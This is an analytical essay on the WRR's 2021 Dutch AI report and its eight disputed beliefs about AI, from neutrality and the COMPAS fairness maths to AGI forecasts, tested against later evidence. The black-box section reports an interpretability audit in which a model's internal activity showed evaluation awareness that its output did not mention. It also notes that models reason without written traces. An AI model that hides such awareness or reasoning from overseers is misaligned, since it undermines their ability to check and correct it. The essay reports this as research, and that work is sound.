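# Demystification in the Dutch WRR report on AI: the argument, the eight disputed beliefs and the response

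## What is the demystification task, and why did the WRR set it?

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid, or WRR) is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions that span policy fields. In November 2021 it presented a report on artificial intelligence (AI), *Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie*, which sets out five tasks for a society that wants to integrate the technology. The first is demystification, by which the council meant correcting unrealistic images of AI, both hopeful and fearful, so that public debate focuses on the right questions.

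### The request and the report

The advice began with a cabinet request, which the State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate submitted on behalf of the ministers collectively on 11 June 2018 (Blok 2021, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). The request's central sentence calls for research across disciplines into the impact of AI on "public values" (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues 2021, *Opgave AI*). In Dutch policy, this broad term includes privacy, equal treatment, safety, health and sound decision-making by the state.

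The link between values and myths about AI is not obvious, but it came up early, at a kick-off meeting on 2 October 2018. More than seventy people from ministries, companies, universities and advisory bodies attended, and the prime minister was there for the first part. According to the WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), Maarten de Rijke, a professor of AI at the University of Amsterdam, said there was much confusion about what AI is and can do, so people did not always discuss the questions most relevant to society. In what amounts to an example, Catelijne Muller, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, said that forecasts of how many jobs AI would destroy differed so widely that they mainly showed how little anyone knew. She thought it more important to ask how AI could enter the workplace well and what people would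 need to do their jobs better.

The project group then spoke with more than 170 outside experts. The council's covering letter to the prime minister is dated 5 November 2021, and the report came out on 11 November. In 2023, Springer published *Mission AI*, the WRR's English edition for readers in other countries.

### AI as a system technology

Everything in the report hangs on a classification. The council places AI in the same family as the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer, and calls the members of this family system technologies. Three characteristics define them:

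- They are pervasive, turning up in every sector and in all kinds of products.
- They keep improving, so that they become cheaper and more efficient.
- They make complementary innovations possible, as electricity did for domestic appliances.

The criteria come from economics, where Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in 1992. The council chose "system technology" instead because economists who use the older term mostly try to measure growth, while the council wanted to follow qualitative change in society. "System" refers both to the other technologies that such a technology needs in order to work (electricity needs generators and cables, AI needs data and chips) and to the systems it changes in the society that adopts it.

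AI meets the first two criteria easily. The council was more tentative about the third, because it thought AI was too young for the complementary innovations to be demonstrated conclusively. It also relied on forecasts of large productivity gains by consultancies such as McKinsey, PwC and Accenture. This is slightly awkward in a report that later warns against inflated expectations, though the classification could still hold if the forecasts proved wrong.

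What follows from the classification is mostly modesty about prediction. Thomas Edison took his gramophone for an office dictation machine. City dwellers expected the car to clean up the streets, which it did as far as horse dung was concerned. If AI is a technology of this kind, the council reasoned, nobody can draw up a complete list of the public values it will touch, and a government does better to work on the process by which society and technology adapt to each other. The WRR divides that process into five tasks, each with a guiding question:

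- Demystification: what are we talking about?
- Contextualisation, or making AI function in practice: how will it work?
- Engagement: who should be involved?
- Regulation: what rules are required?
- Positioning: how do we relate to other countries?

The tasks overlap and have no fixed order in time, but demystification has a certain priority because people who misunderstand a technology will have trouble saying who should have a voice in it or which rules it needs.

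### From toasters to wrong questions

The council remarks that there are no myths about lawnmowers or toasters, because anyone can see what they are for. A system technology has no single purpose, and much of it operates unseen inside other products, so people have to imagine what it is and what it will do. They tend to imagine extremes, with some expecting a remedy for every social ill and others expecting catastrophe.

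Prins and colleagues argue that excessive hopes about AI lead to disillusion and thoughtless applications, while excessive fears lead to aversion, so that society misses benefits it could have had. They argue that both also draw attention away from the issues that deserve it. This connects myths with the values the cabinet had asked about, because in the council's view a public that argues about the wrong things cannot protect its values well. The WRR lists legal protection, public confidence, adequate information and the quality of debate among the things at stake. It also warns that excessive hopes may lead society to rely too heavily on AI systems.

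In the Netherlands of 2021, demystification was at least as much a defence of AI against its growing bad name as a warning against hype. According to the WRR, the public debate had started almost ten years earlier with grand visions, but by 2021 its tone had become largely negative. The Netherlands had particular reasons for this. A court had prohibited SyRI, a government system for tracing fraud. The Dutch Tax Administration had used algorithms to look for fraudulent childcare benefit claims and had wrongly accused thousands of parents, an affair that brought down the third Rutte government. The council acknowledged the seriousness of these failures and compared the moment to the first years of the motor car, before seatbelts, number plates and driving tests, when a lot was bound to go wrong. It worried that the bad news would hide what AI could do for society and draw attention away from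 larger dangers that develop more slowly.

### Three patterns, then and now

The council wanted to show that myths are to be expected around new technologies. It looked for recurring patterns in how people received earlier technologies, then for the same patterns around AI, and found three.

New technologies have inspired both utopian hopes and fears of doom. In the nineteenth century the engineer Michel Chevalier called the railway "the most important medium for peace in Europe", and in the 1920s Henry Ford expected the aeroplane, radio and film to bring about a "United States of the World". By contrast, opponents of electric street lighting complained that it violated the separation of light and darkness in Genesis. For AI, the council contrasts Jeff Bezos, who spoke of a golden age, with Elon Musk, who spoke of summoning a demon. It also recalls a rumour from the spring of 2020 that Covid-19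 vaccines would connect people to an AI system.

In a Dutch survey that the council cites, more than half of the respondents had both positive and negative feelings about AI. They saw opportunities in care and safety. Less-educated respondents worried about jobs and the loss of the human factor, while highly educated ones worried about privacy and control over the systems. These views are milder than visions of paradise or apocalypse, and it would be odd to call most of them myths.

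Public contests and demonstrations are another pattern. The locomotive Rocket won a series of trials before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, early car makers raced their vehicles against each other, and Edison put on extravagant displays of electric light in Paris in 1881 and in London in 1882. Such events helped people get to know an unfamiliar machine, but the organisers often controlled the conditions, and rivalry encouraged bold claims about what the machine would soon do elsewhere. The council objects to AI's chess match, television quiz and games of Go for the same reason. Spectators see the performance but not the people and preparations behind it, and then assume the system's abilities would hold up anywhere.

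The WRR opens its book with its main example, an essay published in *The Guardian* on 8 September 2020. The headline said that a robot had written the entire article and asked human readers whether they were scared yet. The robot was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and the essay assured readers that AI would not destroy them. It later emerged that human editors had assembled the essay from passages in eight essays that GPT-3 had produced. One critic compared this to stringing together phrases from spam messages and declaring that the spammers had written *Hamlet*. The WRR notes that humans wrote every word of its book, and it expects humans to keep writing advisory reports and most journalism.

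This was a fair correction of that particular article, but it soon became outdated as a guide to the technology, because language models now write coherent essays of that length without an editor to pick out the good parts. When a staged demonstration is exposed, people learn how the organisers staged it but very little about how long staging will be necessary. The council's treatment of contests and demonstrations does not really separate these two questions.

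The last pattern concerns loaded words. Edison sold direct current and set out to make the public afraid of the alternating current sold by his rival, George Westinghouse. He experimented on a dog to show that alternating current could kill and campaigned for its use in the electric chair. In 1889 a magazine combined "electro" and "execution" into "electrocution". The council's modern example is "killer robot", a name for weapons that identify and attack targets automatically. The council thinks this name biases the debate before anyone has made an argument. "Autopilot" misleads in the opposite direction by suggesting full control where the system only assists. Officials first called SyRI, a fraud detection system, "Black Box", a name unlikely to inspire confidence.

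The council concedes that terms and frames often work better than rational arguments and hard facts, so reasoning cannot always correct a misconception. This is awkward for its own remedy. If the council is right, better information from the government can only partly solve the problem, and much depends on who chooses the terms.

### Does the history carry the argument?

The council's examples show that some people voiced extravagant beliefs about earlier technologies. Chevalier and Ford were enthusiasts, and General Electric, which advertised its appliances as "electric servants" in 1917, had something to sell. The examples do not show how widely the public shared their expectations. The argument for demystification also requires that such beliefs slowed a technology down or sent it in a bad direction. The council does not address this difficulty directly, but its historical chapter contains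 a good deal of relevant material.

Steam, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer all spread around the world while myths about them persisted. When the council explains why one of them, or a related invention, spread slowly, it gives practical reasons. Candles and gas were easier ways to light a home than electricity. Early tractors were less reliable than horses. Factories had to reorganise to accommodate power cables, and companies needed some thirty years after the first barcode scanners to adapt their supply chains. These obstacles belong to contextualisation, the second task, and none of them involves a misconception that somebody could have corrected.

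The better examples of harm done by fear mostly involve technologies that are not system technologies. The council takes one from Calestous Juma, who studied resistance to innovation. Mobile phones and genetically modified crops arrived at about the same time, but the phones met little resistance anywhere, while the crops succeeded in the United States and not in Europe. The different reception of the same crops suggests that something other than the technology made the difference, though it need not have been myth. The council observes that public distrust often concerns the authorities, whom people suspect of doing too little to protect them. Its other example, nuclear power, is weaker still, since the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima really happened. Among system technologies, the closest case is probably the British Red Flag Acts, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead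 of every mechanical vehicle and so kept cars to walking pace. Even there, the legislators' aim was road safety, and the council discusses the acts as clumsy regulation.

AI's own history offers more direct evidence than the history of railways that inflated hopes lead to disillusion. The field has gone through several "winters", periods in which money and interest dried up after researchers had promised too much. The WRR mentions these springs and winters in passing when it distinguishes AI from other digital technologies.

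Some of the fears may have been right. In October 1889 a Western Union worker, John Feeks, was electrocuted while working on cables in New York, and his body hung smoking above the street for 45 minutes. After an outcry in the newspapers and a major inquiry, the city gained more control over the power companies. The council cites the complaint that margarine was unnatural as an example of irrational resistance, but it also reports that early manufacturers of such foods often used colourings and preservatives that damaged people's health. It also defends the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, arguing that they were standing up for workers' rights and did not oppose technology as such.

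The council tells the stories of Feeks and the Luddites under engagement, its third task, where it presents public anger as a force that makes technologies safer and fairer. Under demystification, it treats fear mainly as an obstacle. But exaggerated fears and justified ones look much alike at the time. A New Yorker who was afraid of overhead cables in the summer of 1889 might have got the idea from Edison's propaganda, and would still have been right. Any programme for correcting fears therefore needs a way to tell exaggerated fears from those that later prove justified, and historical analogy does not provide one.

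The council denies that history repeats itself and says that it draws on historical sources pragmatically, for parallels. As parallels, the three patterns give good reason to expect myths about AI and to be wary of contests and catchy names, but much less reason to think that myths decide whether a technology succeeds. The claim about misdirected attention is stronger because it does not depend on what happened to the railways, and one can check it against present debates, as Muller did with the job forecasts.

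### Understanding or facts?

The council also set limits to the task. It concedes that myths have always been part of human life and that nobody will dispel those about AI for good. It also denies that there is a "realistic vision" of AI, because reality is too complex and uncertain. This seems at odds with its call, elsewhere in the same work, for a realistic understanding of what the technology can do. The two are compatible if demystification means debunking particular claims. One doesn't need a complete and correct picture of AI, for example, to show that editors assembled the *Guardian* essay. This approach works much less well for forecasts than for claims about existing systems, because anyone correcting a forecast has to rely on another forecast.

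The motto for the task is stronger in English than in Dutch. Prins and colleagues used "van beeld naar begrip", from image to understanding. In English this became "from fiction to facts", although the description of the accompanying diagram still has "from photo to understanding", an over-literal translation of *beeld*. People can understand a question that remains open, whereas moving from fiction to facts implies that the old belief was false and that the true one is available. The WRR seems to have noticed the problem, because it immediately adds that government does not have to start telling society "the truth".

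The Dutch motto better fits what the council did. The council selected eight beliefs for scrutiny, three about how AI works, two about its future impact and three about digital technology in general. It called them "perceptions" about as readily as "myths", and it said that one of them, the belief that AI is a black box, was not necessarily a myth.

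## Which beliefs about how AI works and how technology should be governed did the report dispute?

The council sorted the eight beliefs into three groups:

- **How AI works:** AI is neutral; AI is more rational than the human mind; AI is a black box.
- **Its future impact:** AI will soon equal humans; malign AI could turn against humans.
- **Digital technology in general:** technology should be regulated as little as possible; there is no alternative to its present form; it is the solution to all of society's problems.

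The two beliefs about future impact are forecasts. The other six concern existing systems or how a society should organise its technology, and the council could argue about them without making predictions.

### Is AI neutral?

People who think AI is neutral usually argue that computers don't get tired, hold grudges or get hungry. The council mentions an Israeli study that appeared to show that judges ruled differently when they were hungry. The makers of COMPAS, an American system that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, recommended "objective, standardized instruments" over subjective judgement alone.

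The council answers that a system without feelings can still treat people unequally, partly because of the data it learns from. An algorithm for handling aircraft at Schiphol airport was trained mostly on KLM's blue planes and failed to recognise a white one from Delta. The same problem does more harm in recruitment, where an Amazon algorithm systematically excluded women.

Good data would not remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose a goal. A hospital algorithm will produce quite different plans from the same records depending on whether managers want the most treatments, the lowest costs or the best staff rosters. Developers also rely on proxies, which are easily measured quantities used in place of the one they care about. A Stanford student's app was meant to judge whether a selfie was good, but he had trained it on the number of likes that photographs received, so it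 measured popularity and routinely marked down older black men. Proxies can also form without anyone choosing them. If developers delete gender from job applications, an algorithm may still infer it from the applicants' choice of words, and postcodes can stand in for ethnicity.

COMPAS draws on a 137-point questionnaire about education, debts, criminal associates, family circumstances and similar matters. The council says that these factors indicate poverty rather than a disposition to crime. But a factor can indicate poverty and still predict reoffending, and the council accepts that the predictions may be correct. The remaining objection is a moral one about whether a court should hold a person's debts against them.

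### What the mathematics of fairness rules out

According to the council, COMPAS overestimated the risk of reoffending for black people and underestimated it for white people. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017) explained how this was possible in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using records of 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida.

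Northpointe's standard is called predictive parity. It requires that, among people rated high-risk, the same share in each group goes on to reoffend. ProPublica's standard is error rate balance, which has two parts. The tool must wrongly rate as high-risk the same share of each group's non-reoffenders (the false positive rate, FPR), and it must miss the same share of each group's reoffenders (the false negative rate, FNR). If p is the group's reoffending rate and PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, then

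FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose the tool identifies 70% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.3) in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and 60% of its high-risk ratings in each group are correct (PPV = 0.6). In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool identifies 350 of them. Since these make up 60% of its high-risk ratings, it also wrongly flags about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool identifies 210 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20%. Although the tool has the same FNR and PPV for both groups, people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk if they belong to the first group.

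The gap in this calculation comes from the difference in reoffending rates, which were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Broward County data. The gap does not depend on any prejudice among the developers.

The council overstates the findings of work of this kind when it writes that it is mathematically impossible to satisfy more than one definition of fairness at once. COMPAS came close to satisfying both predictive parity, at the usual cut-offs, and calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Judged by calibration, COMPAS did not overestimate the risk for black defendants. Chouldechova proved that a fallible tool cannot achieve both predictive parity and error rate balance when reoffending rates differ between groups. This conflict would disappear if the groups reoffended at the same rate or if the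 tool never raised a false alarm.

The correct version of the result supports the council's main point better than the loose version does. It means that somebody has to decide which kind of fairness to give up in a particular setting, and a formula cannot make that decision. The loose version, in which no two definitions are ever compatible, would make fairness look hopeless. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and shows that the harm depends on what the rating is used for. If a high-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the first group of the example will serve on average about 2.7 months more than those in the second. If the rating brings extra help instead, non-reoffenders in the first group will receive more of it.

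The council says that AI "certainly can be" more neutral than people, and it does not conclude that people should avoid AI. COMPAS is a fair illustration, because outsiders could compare thousands of its scores with what happened later. It is much harder to check how a judge's moods affect decisions.

### Is AI more rational than people?

The belief that AI is rational is based on its data and computing power. For example, a medical specialist would have to spend most of the working week reading to keep up with new research, while a computer can search all of it. The Dutch edition describes AI's supposed rationality as superhuman, which is stronger than the English heading, "more rational than the human mind".

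The council first objects that correlation is not the same as cause. A chess program once analysed a collection of games, found that players who gave away their queen often went on to win, and so treated giving away the queen as a good move. The players had made the sacrifice because they could see checkmate coming. The example explains the error well, but it is a poor guide to the limits of machines. Chess computers had been beating world champions for more than two decades when the council wrote, and the makers of a chess program notice when it learns a bad rule because it loses games.

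The council comes closer to the real difficulty when it discusses emotion recognition, software that infers what people feel from their faces or voices. In 2019 Amazon said its Rekognition system could identify eight emotions. Companies sell similar products for job interviews and call centres, and schools in China have used them to check whether pupils are paying attention. According to one forecast, the market would grow from $12 billion in 2018 to $90 billion in 2024. Much of the field goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who in the 1960s divided facial movements into 27 "action units" and concluded that there were six basic emotions. The council says that nobody has proved this scheme correct, and that people seem to express feelings differently across cultures and even from one occasion to the next.

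More computing power does not help, because the software may measure a frown accurately and still be wrong about anger. The mistakes also go undetected, since an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a pupil cannot easily prove that she was listening. I would divide tasks by whether mistakes come to light, though the council presents missing feedback only as one reason why pseudoscience survives.

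The council also suspects that some praise of machine rationality is salesmanship. Promoters of self-driving cars often cite the 1.2 million people who die on the roads every year and the 95% of accidents caused by human error. The council follows the critic Meredith Broussard, who replies that such a high percentage is to be expected because nearly all drivers are human. The figure does not show how often a machine would crash on the same roads. The council does accept the narrower claim that AI can process more data than people and find patterns they would miss.

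### Four kinds of black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. The council objects that people use the term for four different situations, though it does not call the belief that AI is a black box simply false. It leaves the details of the remedies to others, but its examples suggest most of them.

| What "black box" can mean | Example | What would help |
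|---|---|---|
| Laypeople do not understand the system, but experts do | A lift, or the decision tree of an older expert system | Enough trained people to explain and repair it |
| Outsiders have no access to the data or the algorithm | Trade secrets, confidential fraud detection, records that nobody kept | Disclosure rules, better contracts, record-keeping |
| The process is too large to trace easily | The selection of posts on a Facebook timeline | Time, data and tools for investigators |
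| The system follows a logic foreign to human thought | Image recognition from patterns in single pixels | Research into the workings of such systems |

The distinction is useful because the obstacle is often legal or administrative rather than technical. If a supplier refuses to show a city its algorithm, the city needs a different contract. Some cases are harder than they look in the table. When several government systems use one another's decisions, it may be possible to understand each step but practically impossible to reconstruct how the steps led to the final decision.

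The comparison with a lift does not fit the large language models that became common after 2021. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind the abilities that emerge from it, as a mechanic understands a lift. The council asked whether such systems are incomprehensible in principle or whether people would understand them given enough time. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of AI models, have still not settled this, and two leading teams have adopted less ambitious goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards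 safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months.

Partial explanations have improved considerably. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe in words the lists of numbers inside the model, and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that an evaluation was under way, although its written output did not mention one. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing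 out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to inspect and makes it more urgent to improve methods for examining internal activity directly.

In 2026, researchers can often find out something about what a model was representing at a given moment, but they cannot fully explain how it arrives at its answers. The fourth kind of black box is therefore real for now. The council's practical warning against concluding that nobody can control a system that nobody fully understands still holds, at least in part. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, ProPublica needed only scores and outcomes to measure the system's errors. But opacity is sometimes a good reason not to use a system. A court that must give a defendant reasons for its decision cannot meet that duty by citing an error rate.

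### Rules, alternatives and solutions

The last group of beliefs concerns Silicon Valley rather than AI. The belief that technology needs as few rules as possible has two sources that contradict each other. Technological determinists think regulation is futile because technology follows its own course and society has to adapt, a view expressed in the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Adapts". Instrumentalists see technology as a mere tool, like a hammer that can build a house or kill someone, so they think the law should regulate the user rather than the technology. The council finds some truth in both views but argues that society and technology shape each other. It adds that every system technology has prompted calls to leave it unregulated, that this approach always needed correction later, and that rules and standards can make a technology easier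 to use.

Much of the council's discussion, though, is about where the belief came from. It covers the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy of free markets, the hackers' taste for disruption, and the "cypherpunks", who hoped that cryptography would put people beyond the reach of governments. The council quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who no longer believed that freedom and democracy were compatible, and notes that Uber built a program to evade inspectors. This is good intellectual history, and the council admits that many in Silicon Valley think otherwise. But people can oppose regulation without having read Rand, and the belief could be right even if its origins are disreputable.

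According to the belief that there is no alternative, giant companies, mass data collection and advertising are part of digital technology itself, so anyone who wants the benefits must accept them too. The council disputes this with real counterexamples. In 2000 researchers at Georgia Tech designed an "Aware Home", an early smart home whose residents would keep full ownership of their data. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has shown that public money paid for much of the research behind the iPhone, including the internet, GPS and touchscreens. Computing belonged first to the Cold War state and later, in part, to idealists from the Californian counterculture.

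One counterexample, such as the Aware Home, is enough to refute the claim that only one form is possible. It does not show that another form could displace the present one, and the Aware Home was a research project that did not have to survive in a market. The council expressly leaves aside whether particular alternatives are realistic, so its argument does not refute the more modest belief that alternatives exist but may be expensive and hard to reach.

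Technosolutionism, the last belief on the list, is the habit of treating social questions as problems that technology can solve. The writer Evgeny Morozov, who popularised the criticism, objects that many of these "problems" are not problems at all. Obscurity protects privacy and professional confidences, and inefficiency gives people room to practise, for example when they are learning to cook or speak a language. Solutionism can also reduce an activity to the part that a machine can optimise. Some patients visit their doctor for reassurance or company, and even an accurate online diagnosis gives them neither. The council agrees that technology helps with many problems, but it cites the Dutch coronavirus app as a case in which the authorities turned to technology too quickly.

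Hardly anyone literally believes that technology solves everything, although Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt came close. The tendency to rely on technology is clearer in budgets. In *Fairy Tales That Make Life Harder* (2026), a keynote published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Martijn Logtenberg says that the previous cabinet committed 800 million euros to AI in healthcare because it believed AI could halve administrative work by 2030. He says the minister would have preferred structural funding but could get it only by proving that the technology worked, which was not yet possible. Logtenberg thinks AI appeals to governments because it seems to let them avoid harder choices, such as raising taxes or cutting care.

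### Errors or political positions?

These three beliefs mix facts with preferences. "Regulation never works" is a factual claim, and there is historical evidence against it. "Technology should be regulated as little as possible" is a view about how much risk people should bear for freedom and innovation, so historical examples can't disprove it. "There is no alternative" is a factual claim if it means that nothing else could be built, but a political one if it means that nothing else is worth the trade-offs. Technosolutionism is mostly a way of thinking, and whether it leads to a mistake depends on the case.

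Calling all of them myths can therefore mislabel a political view as a misconception. A citizen who favours light regulation may have weighed the same facts as the council and come to a different conclusion. The council had just argued that mathematics cannot replace a political discussion about fairness, yet the word "myth" can cut short a political discussion about regulation in much the same way. The full report softens the effect by often using the word "perceptions", but in the short illustrated version the WRR says that it distinguishes and debunks ("ontkracht") eight myths.

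The council could reply that it only wanted to expose political views presented as facts. That is a fair defence of its criticism of determinism, since someone who says regulation is futile avoids arguing that it is undesirable. The defence is weaker when the council criticises people who state their preference openly.

### Is AI itself inevitable?

The council denies that the present form of digital technology is inevitable, but it comes close to saying that AI itself is inevitable. WRR's web page on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence*, states that AI will fundamentally change people's lives and spread into ever more domains, and that a society that fails to prepare may be stuck with a technology that does not serve its interests. WRR's animation *Five tasks for embedding AI in society* (2023) also assumes the change will happen and asks viewers to help shape it.

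Some Dutch researchers dispute this. In *Waardengedreven AI* ("value-driven AI"), Van Rooij (2025), a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, accuses the association of Dutch universities and two trade unions of pushing AI into academic life thoughtlessly and without the consent of staff and students. Van Rooij refers readers to a position paper against the uncritical adoption of AI in academia, an open letter that by then had more than 1,200 signatures, and a Radboud press release headlined with the claim that AI at universities is not inevitable and that resistance is possible and necessary. Logtenberg is sceptical for a different reason. He cites an overview of business surveys in which 69% of firms said they used AI but only 11% reported a measurable effect on productivity, and he questions whether AI is something to live with and govern rather than to fight.

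The surveys are weak evidence against the council because its own historical account includes many technologies that took decades to produce benefits. The argument about consent is stronger because it does not depend on whether AI works.

The council would probably answer with two claims from its report: embedding is mutual adaptation, in which society and the technology change each other, and the purpose and use of a new technology are not fixed in advance. Electricity reached both Europe and the United States, but Europeans treated the grid early on as a public service and connected households sooner and more cheaply, while American networks followed commercial interests. On this view, AI is almost certain to spread through society as a whole, but its role in a given university or hospital is still open. The critics could accept much of that, since a university that bans chatbots from its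 courses is also shaping the technology.

The remaining disagreement is about whether people should first ask if an organisation should use AI at all, as van Rooij and Logtenberg want. The council's list of eighteen questions for organisations that want to use AI covers goals, data, design and effects, but does not explicitly include that one. It does include whether anyone has properly analysed current practice and whether the system rests on pseudoscience, and an honest answer to either could stop a project.

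## Were human-level AI and dangerous AI rightly called myths?

Two forecasts on the council's list of myths, "AI will soon equal humans" and "malign AI could turn against humans", can now be tested against five years of evidence. The council concedes much to both in the text under these headings, although listing them as myths seemed to reject them outright.

### The case against "soon"

The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across all intellectual tasks, to arrive in 2029. DeepMind and several other companies had declared AGI their goal. The council replied that all the AI of its day was narrow, with each system built for a specific task. It agreed with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that narrow and general intelligence are not on a continuum, so a system can keep improving at its task without becoming more general.

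The council's main example was IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Nearly 95% of the answers in that quiz are titles of Wikipedia pages, so Watson could win by searching this material, without having mastered human language. According to the council, a cancer centre at the University of Texas stopped working with Watson in 2017 because some of the system's recommendations were unsafe and incorrect.

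To explain why people expect too much of AI, the council used what the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis call the "AI gap", which has three parts. People credulously assume that a machine is intelligent when it does something for which a human needs intelligence. They mistake progress on easy problems for progress on hard ones. They also underestimate how hard it is to make a system robust, for example to extend hands-free driving from motorways to city centres. The council concluded that AGI was far beyond the methods of the time and would take further fundamental breakthroughs.

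The council did not call AGI impossible, though, and it criticised people who dismissed the idea. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that companies were investing heavily in AGI, while nobody was colonising Mars. He found it odd to build a train heading for a cliff and then reassure the passengers that it would run out of fuel first. The council sided with Russell and said the goal of building AGI must be taken very seriously.

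### What became of narrow AI

The claim that all AI is narrow has held up worst. It was already somewhat doubtful in 2021, since GPT-3, the language model in the council's opening example, could write plausibly about almost anything. OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a single system that leads in software engineering, cybersecurity, science, professional work and the use of computers and browsers. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems.

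The council's two categories, narrow AI and AGI, did not cover a machine that can attempt nearly any intellectual task but does some very well and others badly. Such a machine is too general to be narrow AI, but it is not necessarily AGI.

The claim about methods is harder to judge because the council did not say what would count as a fundamental breakthrough. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. When the council wrote its report, GPT-3 already used pre-training (the "P" in its name), and DeepMind had already trained its Go programs with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers have since greatly improved both techniques, which have taken AI much further than the council expected. Whether they can lead to human-level AI is still disputed. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers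 do not believe AGI is imminent* discusses a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the 2026 models, and some of those researchers may have changed their minds.

### Do contests still mislead?

The council's warning about contests has held up better. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize later verified a score of 100% for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard set-up. Either score is a very large improvement within a year, but the council wanted spectators to ask about things like the gap of about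 30 points between the two set-ups.

The council's objection to staged performances doesn't apply to evidence from open mathematical problems. Nobody can prepare a machine in advance to give an answer that nobody knows, and mathematicians can check a proof however it was produced.

It does apply to the step from test scores to ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why performance on the two differs. Many benchmarks measure progress against earlier AI rather than against people, many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. The three work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored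 65% on average against the standard Epoch sets for human work.

The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

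This looks very much like the robustness gap that Marcus and Davis described, but in office work instead of city traffic. It is less clear that the gap puts the models below human level, because most people would also fail to meet the standard of a specialist research group, and two of the Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The results show that the models could not yet replace Epoch's staff, but this might change quickly. In an earlier Epoch experiment, AI failed all the tasks that one researcher took from his own job, but he forecast that it would no longer do so by the end of the decade.

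### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think the forecast has come true. A commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI was here. It judged language models by the standard people use to recognise general intelligence in one another, rather than demanding perfection, and concluded that their breadth and depth were sufficient. In a reply, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the claim relies on functionalism, a theory of mind that emphasises how a system behaves, and that AGI has arrived only "if we squint".

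On the stricter definition, which requires AI to match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, Epoch's results count against the commentary. By that definition, the council was right that AGI would not come soon, if "soon" meant within five years, though the council gave no number. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not yet passed, so nobody can say he was wrong. "Far beyond our reach" is a poor description of AGI when scholars now disagree about whether AI already qualifies.

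The council could have reconsidered its view for the English edition, which WRR's *Mission AI. The New System Technology* (2023) announced at the end of January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chapter on myths still described all AI as narrow and AGI as a very distant prospect. The edition was a translation of a 2021 report, so it may not reflect a new judgement, but foreign readers read the old verdict just as its main premise was becoming doubtful.

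### Intelligence without malice

The council traces the fear of malign AI through *Frankenstein* back to the Greek myths, and argues that people who hold it are projecting human traits such as jealousy, a lust for power and a fear of death onto machines. It quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who compares the idea that superintelligent robots will enslave people to the worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and says that being smart does not supply the goal. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the same point by linking the desire for domination to testosterone. The council adds that malign AI presupposes AGI, and that speculation about it distracts people from serious threats that already exist.

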